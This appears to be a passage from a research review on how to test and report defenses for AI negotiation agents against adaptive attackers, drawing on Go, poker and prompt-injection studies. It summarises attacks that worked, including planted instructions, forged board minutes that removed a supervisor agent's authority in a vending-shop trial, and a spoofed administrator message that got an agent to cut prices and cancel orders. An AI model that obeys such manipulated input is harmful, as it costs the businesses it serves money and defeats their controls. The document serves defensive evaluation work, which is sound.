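| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

All six models went from an average loss to an average gain, changes far too large to be due to chance. GPT-OSS-120B, which had lost the most, ended up second only to GPT-5.2. The defense takes only a few lines of text and no training, yet it substantially improves results against a known attacker.

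Average target surplus also became positive in the chip rental and the provision-point game. In the auction, Wang and colleagues report that no attacker earned 25 or more after hardening. They had used the same threshold to choose the transcripts, and it would not have counted an attacker that earned 24 every time.

### Small gains in place of losses

An even split would give the target 20. The hardened models kept between 1.55 and 9.30, or 4% to 23% of the surplus, so the rules stopped the average loss but did not restore an equal share.

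The means don't show how much of the shortfall came from lost deals. GPT-5.2 could have reached 9.30 by accepting about 39 of the 100 every time, or by splitting the money evenly in just under half of the negotiations and walking away from the rest. In the first case, the agent needs to bargain harder. In the second, it may have become too suspicious.

The published margins of error suggest that poor terms explain all of Qwen3-32B's shortfall, most of GPT-5.2's and at least part of every other model's. The margins seem to reflect only the spread of the hardened scores, since Qwen3-32B's is zero although its scores before hardening varied. If so, Qwen3-32B earned exactly 5 in every negotiation, so it lost no deals and took 35 of the 100 each time. A mixture of even splits and failures would have given GPT-5.2 a margin of about 4.5, but its published margin is 1.6. Assuming 20 negotiations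 per model, as in the attack test, every model must have closed at least 12 of them, and the average deal was worth less than 12 to each.

The choice of transcripts may be one cause. Every ultimatum negotiation used for the notes had ended in a loss, so the clearest lesson was to refuse anything below cost. A deal that left the target 1 of the 40 would not have counted as a failure, and the model never had such deals to learn from.

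Code that blocks deals below cost would also have stopped the losses. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, tested this kind of code on a seller agent. A language model wrote 50 hostile buyer profiles, including buyers that made up personal crises to force the price down and buyers that planted instructions. The code cut the share of negotiations in which the seller took at least one forbidden action from 88% to zero, and raised the share that ended in an acceptable deal from 12% to 96%.

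When the seller proposes a price below its floor, the lowest price it can accept, the code raises the offer to the floor. If the floor is $90, an offer of $85 becomes $90. This prevents the loss but leaves the seller with no surplus. A buyer that understood the mechanism could keep pressing until the price stopped falling, and would then know the seller's floor. The experiment used fixed buyer profiles, so it doesn't show how often a buyer would discover this.

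### One sentence on re-optimized attacks

Wang and colleagues attacked their hardened agents again, but they report the result only in the last sentence of their conclusion. They write that preliminary evidence suggests the hardened targets still perform strongly against re-optimized attackers in most settings, and that a minority of cases need additional alternating rounds of training. They don't include a table, the number of settings, surplus figures or the size of the new search, so "strongly" might mean that the targets kept 9 of the 40 or only that they avoided a loss.

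Taken at face value, the sentence is mildly encouraging, because a new search should have broken most of the agents again if the notes had blocked only the particular stories in the old transcripts. The notes could plausibly keep working against new attacks in the ultimatum game, where the costly attacks all depended on the same final mistake, accepting less than 30. An instruction never to do that applies whatever the attacker says. The instruction protects less well when the attacker can confuse the target about how the game calculates its payoff, as some of the original attacks did.

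The minority of cases also matters, because an attacker can often choose its target. Wang and colleagues propose repeating the cycle, with a new attacker and a new measurement after every improvement. Researchers have tried this with programs that play the board game Go, but no later study of price negotiation seems to have published such a cycle.

No one has published a measurement of how a hardened agent does against a re-optimized attack when it haggles over a single price, so it isn't known whether such agents hold up or collapse. The closest result in bargaining comes from the reciprocating agent that Piche and colleagues trained. That result favors the defense but depends on repeated play.

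### Fresh attacks on other hardened systems

Two studies of agent security compared attacks before and after adding a defense, and let the attacker adapt to it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests SkillSonar, a guard for agents that load packaged instructions, called skills, for particular tasks. The main evaluation used attacks built before the guard was final. The researchers then reran the original attack search on the finished guard, with the same number of samples and the same three rounds of refinement.

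The guard lowered the attack success rate in all six risk categories, but by very different amounts. For attacks on privacy and data flow, the rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3%. For attacks on the integrity of the agent's specification, it fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An average over the six categories would not show how little the guard helped against specification attacks.

More intensive training can apparently produce a stronger defense. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against many defending models at once, with about as much computation as it uses for the final training stage of its main models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by this model. The attacks were all prompt injections, or instructions hidden in material an agent reads or placed in a user's message, and none involved haggling.

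Wallace and colleagues replayed old human-written attacks on GPT-5.6 in a set of scenarios from a 2025 competition, and all of them failed. GPT-Red, searching for new attacks in the same kind of scenario, succeeded less than 4% of the time. The replay therefore overstated robustness, but only slightly. The gap was much larger for an earlier model, GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red found successful attacks on that model in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

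The figure of under 4% comes from the same attacker that supplied training material for GPT-5.6, so a different attacker might do better. GPT-5.6 did worse on several sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of its training, resisting between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. Wallace and colleagues deliberately put GPT-Red's strongest attacks into one of these sets, and they note that faulty scoring prevents any model from getting a perfect result on some tests. Even so, the same hardened model looks perfect, nearly perfect or mediocre depending on which attacks the tester selects.

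*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) is closer to bargaining but further from a hardened negotiator, because it tests the rules of a simulated market. The most effective rule was mediation. Attackers refined their prompts over repeated attempts, and the strongest attack reduced the market's utility by 13.3%. The market recovered after each disruption. The study defines a market as robust if honest agents still have positive utility under an optimized attack. That is a low standard for a negotiator, since MiniMax-M2.5 would meet it with its 1.55 out of 40.

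### A shop that improved while its customers lost interest

The best-documented field case is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent called Claudius, built on the company's Claude models, ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with employees over Slack. In the first phase, employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

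Anthropic and its partner, the startup Andon Labs, then changed many things at once. They moved Claudius to newer models, let it see what each item had cost, and instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive, with power to approve or refuse financial decisions. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

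After a chief executive was brought in to supervise Claudius, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both gave up the revenue entirely. The chief executive rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, and Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. A developer who tracked only discounts would have greatly overestimated what the chief executive achieved.

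Anthropic credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts, but adds that employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and Claudius eventually announced that a member of staff had won the job. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

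Part of the fall in discounts may therefore reflect weaker attacks rather than a shop that resisted them better. Anthropic could not separate the two because nobody held the customers' effort constant. In this respect a live deployment can be worse than a test against fixed opponents, because customers may lose interest between the measurements before and after a change, while fixed opponents behave the same way in both.

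### The newsroom trial

When Anthropic noticed that its employees' attacks had slowed, it handed the shop to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tried the setups from both phases. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) reports that the older version was strict while only a handful of people used it, and refused to order a PlayStation 5. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them, Katherine Long, needed more than 140 messages to get a two-hour period in which everything was free. A colleague then cited an invented company rule, and the shop dropped all its prices to zero. It also ended up buying a PlayStation, and at one point it was more than $1,000 in the red.

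After a week, the newsroom got the upgraded version, with a newer model and the supervisor. For a while, it rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then returned with a forged company charter and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's authority to approve decisions and had stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told the supervisor that the minutes looked fabricated, and the supervisor demanded confirmation from someone else in the newsroom. After the two agents discussed it further, the supervisor accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

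The upgrade had put a supervisor between the customers and the prices, and Long's second attack used forged minutes to take away that supervisor's authority. Replaying her first approach, a story about a Soviet vending machine, would not have tested that weakness. The agents lost even though they had correctly identified the forgery, so a test that scored only whether they recognized manipulation would have counted the episode as a success.

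The trial is still one anecdote. The Wall Street Journal doesn't say how many attempts on the upgraded shop failed, and its reporters had already practiced on the older version for a week. Anthropic had added no sophisticated new guardrails against manipulation in the second phase, and the model had fewer safeguards than the company's public versions. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. A negotiation that ends after ten turns would avoid that problem. The episode shows that general improvements did not protect this shop from a determined person, but it is weak evidence about negotiators with defenses built specifically against manipulation.

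### A rehearsed attack on a similar shop

GPT-Red later attacked another Andon Labs vending agent, this one in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practice on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at that minimum price, and cancel another customer's order. After trying many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals on the live agent by adding false data that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

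The shop never sold below its price floor, but that floor was only $0.50 for every item, so it prevented almost none of the loss on goods worth $100.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that new safeguards were being tested after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The easiest test to pass would be the same false administrator message sent again. A harder test would add the safeguards to the simulation and let GPT-Red practice against them before it returned to the live shop.

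## Evidence from Go, poker and language-model security

The board game Go has a published record of repeated attack and repair, which price negotiation still lacks. Researchers in poker and language-model security have also tested programs first against known opponents and then against opponents tailored to the particular program.

### Repairs to a Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of search steps, called visits, largely determines how well it plays. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) estimates that a version from late 2023 needs only 64 visits to outplay the best humans.

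Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first attacker caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

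Wang, Gleave and colleagues then blocked the trick with a hard-coded rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. When they repeated the search against the patched program, they found a more damaging attack, in which the attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. Amateurs can beat this attacker, yet it won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The attack also worked without the new rule, so the weakness existed before the patch, and they had found an easier one first.

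KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that attacker against the defended program, using 8% of the compute spent on the defense, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. It won with a slight variant of its old strategy.

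Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker to use a new attack that did not involve rings. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attacker and from a newer ring attacker to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the non-ring attacker's from 91% to zero. A replay test would have ended with these results. Tseng and colleagues instead retrained an older ring attacker against the May version, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The retraining took 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the 41,511 used to train KataGo. With the older attacker's original training included, the total was about 9%.

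### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues then ran the whole cycle themselves nine times. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo. With a moderate amount of search, each new KataGo usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones.

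To check the final version, they trained a fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring. Human players would see all the ring attacks as one mistake to avoid, but KataGo apparently had to learn each variant separately.

The table shows how the results depended on KataGo's search.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
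|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2024 | Retrained attacker | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

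The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. Like the first fresh attacker, a second one did much worse at higher visit counts, winning 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. But the ninth-round attacker, which no version of KataGo had trained against, won more than half its games at 4,096 visits. If Tseng and colleagues had trained only the two fresh attackers, they might have concluded that the program was nearly safe at that setting.

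The fresh attacker's training took less than 5% of the compute behind the defended program. That figure understates the effort the attack required, because most of the program's compute, 21,681 of 28,296 GPU-days, went into teaching KataGo to play Go in the first place. The attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are about a fifth of the remainder, most of which was spent training attackers for the defender to practice against. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defender took 282. Once an attack is known, training a defender to score well against it takes relatively little compute.

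The defense also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With both at 4,096 visits, the original version won 66% of its games against the hardened one.

A third defense replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design caused the vulnerability. The original ring attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retraining took substantial compute, at 409 GPU-days compared with 563 for training the defender.

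### Poker programs that did worse than folding

Developers of poker programs long relied on tournaments to evaluate them. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, every match between the top three programs at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em had a winning margin of less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player that folds every hand loses an average of 750 thousandths per hand, because it gives up a full big blind on half of the hands and half a big blind on the others.

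Two strategies that score evenly against each other may not be equally hard to exploit. *OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player that always chooses rock breaks even against one that chooses at random. An opponent that notices the pattern can beat the first player every time by choosing paper, but no opponent can reliably beat the second.

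Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested poker programs with a method called local best response. The method requires the probability that the program takes each action with each possible hand. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely, then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action the program takes. If the program bets with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones, and the two were equally likely, a bet raises the probability of a strong hand from 50% to 80%.

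The method then calculates what each of its own moves would earn if nobody bet again. Suppose the pot holds *P*, calling costs *c*, and the chance of winning is *w*:

expected gain from calling = *wP* − (1 − *w*)*c*

If the pot is 10, calling costs 5 and the chance of winning is 40%, the expected gain from calling is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. Calling is therefore better than folding, which gains nothing. For a bet, the calculation also includes the chance that the program folds at once. The method chooses the move with the highest expected gain.

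Players usually do bet again, so these choices are not the best possible, and the method's winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

Slumbot, which came second in the tournament, lost 4,020 thousandths of a big blind per hand to this method, and Act1, which came third, lost 3,302. Two older programs from the University of Alberta lost even more. All four would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Lisý and Bowling could not get the winner in time to test it. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the tournament, but it lost more than Act1 to this method.

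All three top programs had computed their strategies in a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes the losses to the limited bet sizes, because the programs have to translate any other bet into one of those sizes. Lisý and Bowling put more of the blame on the grouping of hands. Slumbot lost its 4,020 to an opponent that used only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets, which probably needed no translation. Either way, tournament opponents built on the same simplifications had little chance of exposing the fault.

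### When a search fails

The same method could also make a weak program look sound. When it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first round of betting, it won only 763 thousandths from Slumbot, about what a player would lose by folding every hand. It won 3,763 when it had to wait until the third round to bet. The first result was lower because the method bet too early, before it had learned much about Slumbot's cards.

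Another program distinguished every hand but had studied only a few bet sizes. The method lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand to it when restricted to those sizes, but won 2,403 when it had 56 sizes available in the last two rounds. Timbers and colleagues also report that the method's results vary dramatically with the bets allowed.

DeepStack, a later program, did much better. It works out its strategy afresh at each decision instead of looking it up in a solution to a simplified game. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), a group that included Lisý and Bowling, whose method it was, tried the method on the program with a variety of allowed bets. The method never made a profit and lost over 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand. DeepStack had learned from randomly generated poker situations and not from games against the method, so this was not a replay test.

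Moravčík and colleagues say that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses requires a method that looks further ahead. Its matches against people somewhat support the first explanation. Thirty-three professionals, with cash prizes for the top three, played 44,852 hands against it over four weeks and lost an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Eleven of them completed the full 3,000 hands, which gave them time to try to adapt, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. These results are far from proof that DeepStack is hard to exploit, but it held up against both a calculated attack and professional players.

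### Twelve defenses for language models

In language-model security, the attacker writes text, as a counterpart in a negotiation does. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses meant to stop either prompt injections or jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce forbidden content. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense, and these attacks succeeded in over 90% of cases against most of the defenses.

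Fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a model trained to resist prompt injections, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Against two defenses that changed only the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. The adaptive search did somewhat worse against a filter called PIGuard, succeeding 71% of the time.

These percentages are not the chance that a single message works, since the attackers had ample computing power and could refine each attempt.

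MELON is a defense that relies on a hidden second run of the model. The search for attacks against it succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works and in 95% with full knowledge of its design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but a patient attacker could mostly do without that knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 people. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. An automated search can therefore fail in nearly a third of cases where an attack exists. The result compares a crowd with one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than a program.

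### A smaller gap in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues found a smaller difference in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026). They ran fixed attacks and six adaptive ones on seven published defenses and recorded the most successful attack of each kind. With Qwen3-4B as the defended model, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. The average rise across the two models was 15.8 points.

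Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which are expensive, on 40 selected as vulnerable. Picking the highest of six results from so few cases also tends to exaggerate the adaptive figure.

However, their attackers may have been weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. PIGuard, MELON and the injection-trained model appear in both studies, and none of them exceeded 50% in the later one. The models and test cases also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the attackers' effort.

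Some defenses have held up better under adaptive attack. He et al. trained a model to check, before each action, that it follows from the user's request. Each of the six attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. All six attacks were automated, so human testers might do better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a partial gain from training a model alongside an attacker that keeps learning. Three standard attack methods succeeded against the original model in 45% to 62% of cases and against the trained one in 7% to 25%.

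Training on an adaptive attacker's output can also make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. When He et al. added this output to an ordinary training set, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The attacker had settled on two templates that worked, so the model learned to recognize those two.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs a new search for attacks against whatever defense is in place, including one trained on the benchmark's earlier attacks. The most robust designs in its tests restricted where the agent could get the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, and did not try to recognize malicious text.

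### How far the comparison holds for bargaining

The percentages in these studies can't be applied directly to a negotiator. An attacker that wins 81% of its Go games defeats its opponent outright in those games, whereas a successful attack in bargaining might only move the price from 60 to 55. The selling agent can also walk away without losing anything, and a buyer that pushes too hard may end up without a deal.

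Poker is a little closer to negotiation because folding resembles walking away, although a player who always folds still pays the forced bets. A poker program that does worse than always folding is like an agent that does worse than making no deals, as five of the six sellers did on average in the chip-rental attacks. But poker has no safeguard as simple as a price floor.

The attackers in these studies also had better access than most suppliers would. In Go, they could run KataGo's neural network on any position, and the poker method needed the program's probabilities for every possible hand. Some of the attacks on language-model filters used the filter's confidence score. A supplier without a copy of the agent sees only messages and prices.

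However, using an attack takes much less access than finding one. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked with Tseng and colleagues, studied the games of the attacker trained against the May 2024 version. On the third attempt, Pelrine beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits with no computer help during the game. The original ring attack also worked on other Go programs that its attacker had never trained against. Similarly, one well-equipped supplier, or a researcher who publishes an attack, could provide it to people who have no copy of the negotiating agent.

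Cost is a more serious limit. A search that costs *C* and raises the attacker's profit by *g* per deal pays for itself after *C*/*g* deals. In the chip rental, the search raised the buyer's mean surplus against GPT-5.2 by 18.90, so a search costing 1,890 would need 100 rentals to break even. If the seller's company changed the agent after 50 rentals, the buyer would lose money on the search. Go researchers could use thousands of GPU-days without having to recover the cost.

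Other differences make a negotiator harder to defend than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favor the defender. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves each turn, and the program is far stronger than any human. A counterpart in a negotiation can write anything, and language models still make elementary bargaining mistakes. Making a Go program robust also need not, in principle, weaken its play, whereas a negotiator that becomes too suspicious loses good deals.

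The more successful defenses against prompt injection depend on separating the user's instructions from outside content, and bargaining blurs that separation. An agent that summarizes a web page should never follow instructions on the page, so a defense can check each action against the user's request alone. A negotiator has to let the counterpart's messages affect its offers, because a rival bid or a tight deadline may be real and may justify a different price. Developers can still prevent the counterpart from influencing some decisions, such as the price floor and who may authorize an exception.

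## How to test and report a negotiation defense

A developer can test a negotiation agent by adapting the methods that exposed weaknesses in Go and poker programs. The developer decides what the attacker knows and can gain, freezes the agent, searches for damaging attacks within a stated budget, and measures how well the strongest ones work in new negotiations. Human testers then try to beat the same agent. If the developer later changes the agent, the results no longer apply and someone has to repeat the search.

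### Before the search

The developer should report what the attacker knows. A reasonable default, following Kerckhoffs, is an attacker that knows the prompt, the rules and the name of the underlying model but not the reservation price. The developer should also report how many messages the attacker can send, whether it has a copy of the agent to practice on, and whether it can start again under a new name after a failed attempt.

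The developer also has to define the attacker's profit. In a price negotiation, it is the attacker's surplus. In a supply contract, the developer has to put a value on delivery dates, penalties and liability as well, because a search that rewards only a better price will miss attacks that win concessions on the other terms.

The developer freezes the defense by recording the model version, prompt, settings and surrounding code, and not changing them until the test is over. If the developer fixes faults during the search for attacks, different attacks are tested against different agents, and the final figure doesn't describe any one of them. Freezing also makes the attacker's task easier. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Reasoning* that a small neural network was enough to exploit a frozen program, because a fixed opponent is much easier to learn about than one that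 is still learning.

### Searching within a budget

Their program, Solly, plays a bluffing game called Liar's Poker. In the smallest version, each player holds three random digits from 1 to 3. The players take turns bidding on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, and each bid must be higher than the last. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can raise it once or let it stand, and wins if the digit appears at least that often.

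After training Solly, Dewey and colleagues froze it and trained each opponent for a million steps with the sole goal of beating it. The table shows the results of the two-player game.

| Solly's opponent | Hands | Solly's win rate | Solly's winnings per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | $19 |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | $9 |
| Expert human players | 100 | 48% | −$4 |
| Opponent trained against Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 |

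A tester who had used only the two language models would have concluded that Solly makes money. Dewey and colleagues describe the last result as a lower bound on what an ideal opponent could win. They also tried a larger network, which did no better, so the network's size probably did not limit the attacker. Longer training or a different method might still have increased the attacker's winnings.

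The same test can measure progress. In the three-player game, trained opponents won about one unit per round from an early version of Solly but only about a quarter of a unit from later ones.

The developer's budget for finding attacks should depend on how much an attacker could gain. If a supplier stands to gain 50,000, a search that costs 500 and finds no successful attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe from that supplier. The developer should report the number of attack variants, the number of negotiations played with each, the model that wrote the variants and the total cost. The developer should also use at least two kinds of search, since different methods missed different weaknesses in poker. If the agent will meet the same suppliers repeatedly, one of the attackers should learn from past deals, for instance by simulating the agent.

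### Scoring the best attacks

Luck inflates the best scores in a search for attacks, so the developer should rerun the leading attacks and discard their search scores. If the developer uses the rerun to choose among ten finalists, the winner needs another set of negotiations, because choosing the highest score lets luck inflate it again.

The matching-pennies experiment in *Do Language Models Mix?* shows how to separate choosing an attack from scoring it. The experiment multiplied one option's prize by 2, 4 or 8 for the first player, who wants the choices to match. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other pattern. At the highest prize, all six models chose the option with the larger prize in at least 95% of replies.

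The study split each prompt's replies in half and chose the opponent's action from one half. The three commercial models gave ten replies per prompt, so the choice against them rested on only five. The table shows the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff. The last column gives the upper confidence limit on that gain for an opponent that knows the model's exact choice probabilities.

| Model | Gain without a randomizer | Gain with a randomizer | Upper limit with a randomizer |
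|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 15.5% |

The last column shows that the sample is too small to rule out a gain of as much as 14.3% for a better-informed opponent, even when Claude Haiku 5.5 has a randomizer. A reader who saw only the middle columns might think the randomizer makes the model safe.

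Some faults did not show up in the averages at all. When both matching outcomes paid the same, Gemma 4 without the randomizer chose each option half the time overall, as it should. But it did so only because it always chose the option listed first, and the study listed each option first in half of the prompts. An opponent that knew the order would have won every round.

A defense is also useless if the agent doesn't use it. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal, but in only 7% when one prize was larger. A negotiator that can decide when to use a price checker could similarly fail to use it, so developers should record how often it calls the checker.

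The study's author chose this measure of gains after reading the replies, which left some room to pick a flattering or dramatic one. Developers can avoid that doubt by fixing the scoring rules before the search. They also need enough fresh negotiations. If a seller's surplus has a standard deviation of 10 units, 20 negotiations give a margin of error of about 4.4 units, and 500 reduce it to 0.9.

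### Human testers and later changes

People can find attacks that an automated search misses, so they should also attack the same frozen agent, with time to practice and a reward that depends on their profit. But few people will play enough negotiations to measure a weakness precisely. Solly's two-player opponents were veterans of high-stakes games, but five of them played only 20 hands each. The margin of error on Solly's $4 loss is about $20, so it's unclear which side was better.

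Human testers are more useful for finding tactics than for measuring how well they work. When a person gets an unusually good deal, the developer can write that person's approach into an attacking model's prompt and run the model hundreds of times to see how often the approach succeeds.

The developer should run a new search for attacks after any later change to the agent, including an update to the underlying model that they didn't ask for. They can replay the old attacks as a quick first check, but should label the result as a replay.

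### What to report

The developer should report two main figures: the agent's average surplus against an ordinary mix of opponents, and the lowest surplus found in the search, along with the search budget. The developer should also report how often the agent accepts a deal worse than walking away and how often it loses a deal that could have benefited both sides.

Surplus and lost deals belong together because

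average surplus = share of possible deals closed × average surplus per closed deal

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 reached almost the same average in different ways. Claude closed 99% of the possible deals and kept 70% of the surplus in each, while GLM-5.1 closed 95% and kept 72%. GPT-4o-mini did worse on both measures, closing 52% and keeping 36%.

An agent can bargain well even if its proposals are often rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

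The count of lost deals should include negotiations that end because the agent makes an invalid move. Wang and colleagues excluded these negotiations, which is reasonable in a study of bargaining tactics. But a company still loses the sale, and an attacker might learn to cause these invalid moves.

The number of negotiations tested matters as much as the rate at which a model accepts deals worse than walking away. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 13 models 600 cases in which no acceptable deal existed, and 12 of the models never agreed to a deal. With 95% confidence, each of those 12 models' rates is below 0.5% against the counterparts tested. Huang and colleagues plotted every negotiation as a point, with the buyer's result on one axis and the seller's on the other. Such a plot also shows rare losses that an average would hide.

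"Worst found" is the accurate name for the lowest score because it refers only to the attacks someone has tried. A developer can report a "worst case" only when a complete check, or code, or a proof guarantees it. A weaker search usually produces a better-looking score, so the worst found surplus means little unless the report also states the search budget. Ideally, someone other than the developer should run the search, because a developer can get a better score by stopping early.

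A graph of how the lowest surplus found changes with the search budget shows whether that surplus was still falling when the search stopped. If the curve has flattened, more of the same kind of search will probably not lower the surplus much, but a different kind of search might.

An equilibrium is a useful reference where theory gives a clear prediction. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compared language models' results with the equilibria of auctions, markets and public-goods games that were simple enough to solve. It also tested the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchoring and pressure.

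Comparing an agent's surplus with what it would earn at equilibrium helps explain a low result, since the agent may be in a weak position where even perfect play would earn little. But an agent that departs from equilibrium loses nothing until an opponent exploits the departure, so the comparison can't replace a test against actual attackers.

### A sample results table

The figures below are invented. They describe a seller in the chip-rental game before and after its developer added a list of rules. A deal in this game creates a surplus of 40.

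| Invented results | Original seller | Hardened seller |
|---|---|---|
| Average surplus, ordinary buyers | 21.0 | 19.5 |
| Lost deals, ordinary buyers | 3% | 9% |
| Surplus against the old attack | −8.0 | 17.0 |
| Worst found surplus, 60 variants | −8.0 | 11.0 |
| Worst found surplus, 600 variants | −11.0 | 5.0 |
| Worst found surplus, 6,000 variants | −12.0 | 4.5 |
| Deals below cost, strongest attack | 88% | 2% |
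| Lost deals, strongest attack | 1% | 6% |

The replay makes the hardened seller look almost as strong against an attacker as against ordinary buyers. A new search of the same size lowers its surplus from 17 to 11, and a search ten times larger lowers it to 5. The rules still help a lot, since even the largest search leaves the hardened seller 16.5 units better off than the original seller.

That protection also lowered the seller's average surplus against ordinary buyers. Nearly all of the fall came from lost sales, since both sellers earned about 21.5 per closed deal. The developer might try rules that make the seller less suspicious, and would then need to search again. A real report would also give margins of error, the number of fresh negotiations and a description of the attacker.

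### Combining the average with the worst found

A company earns the average over its actual customers, and most of them may never study its agent. The owner could therefore object that the worst found surplus matters little. Whether it does depends on how many counterparts adapt. Let *q* be their share, *A* the average surplus against ordinary counterparts and *W* the surplus against adaptive ones. Then

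expected surplus = (1 − *q*)*A* + *qW*

The conceding seller earned about 27 from scripted buyers and 4 from the buyer that knew its schedule, while the fixed-price seller earned 20 from both. The conceding seller is the better choice as long as

27(1 − *q*) + 4*q* > 20

which holds until *q* reaches 7/23, or about 30%. If a tenth of buyers know the schedule, the conceding seller earns 24.7 per negotiation. If half do, it earns 15.5.

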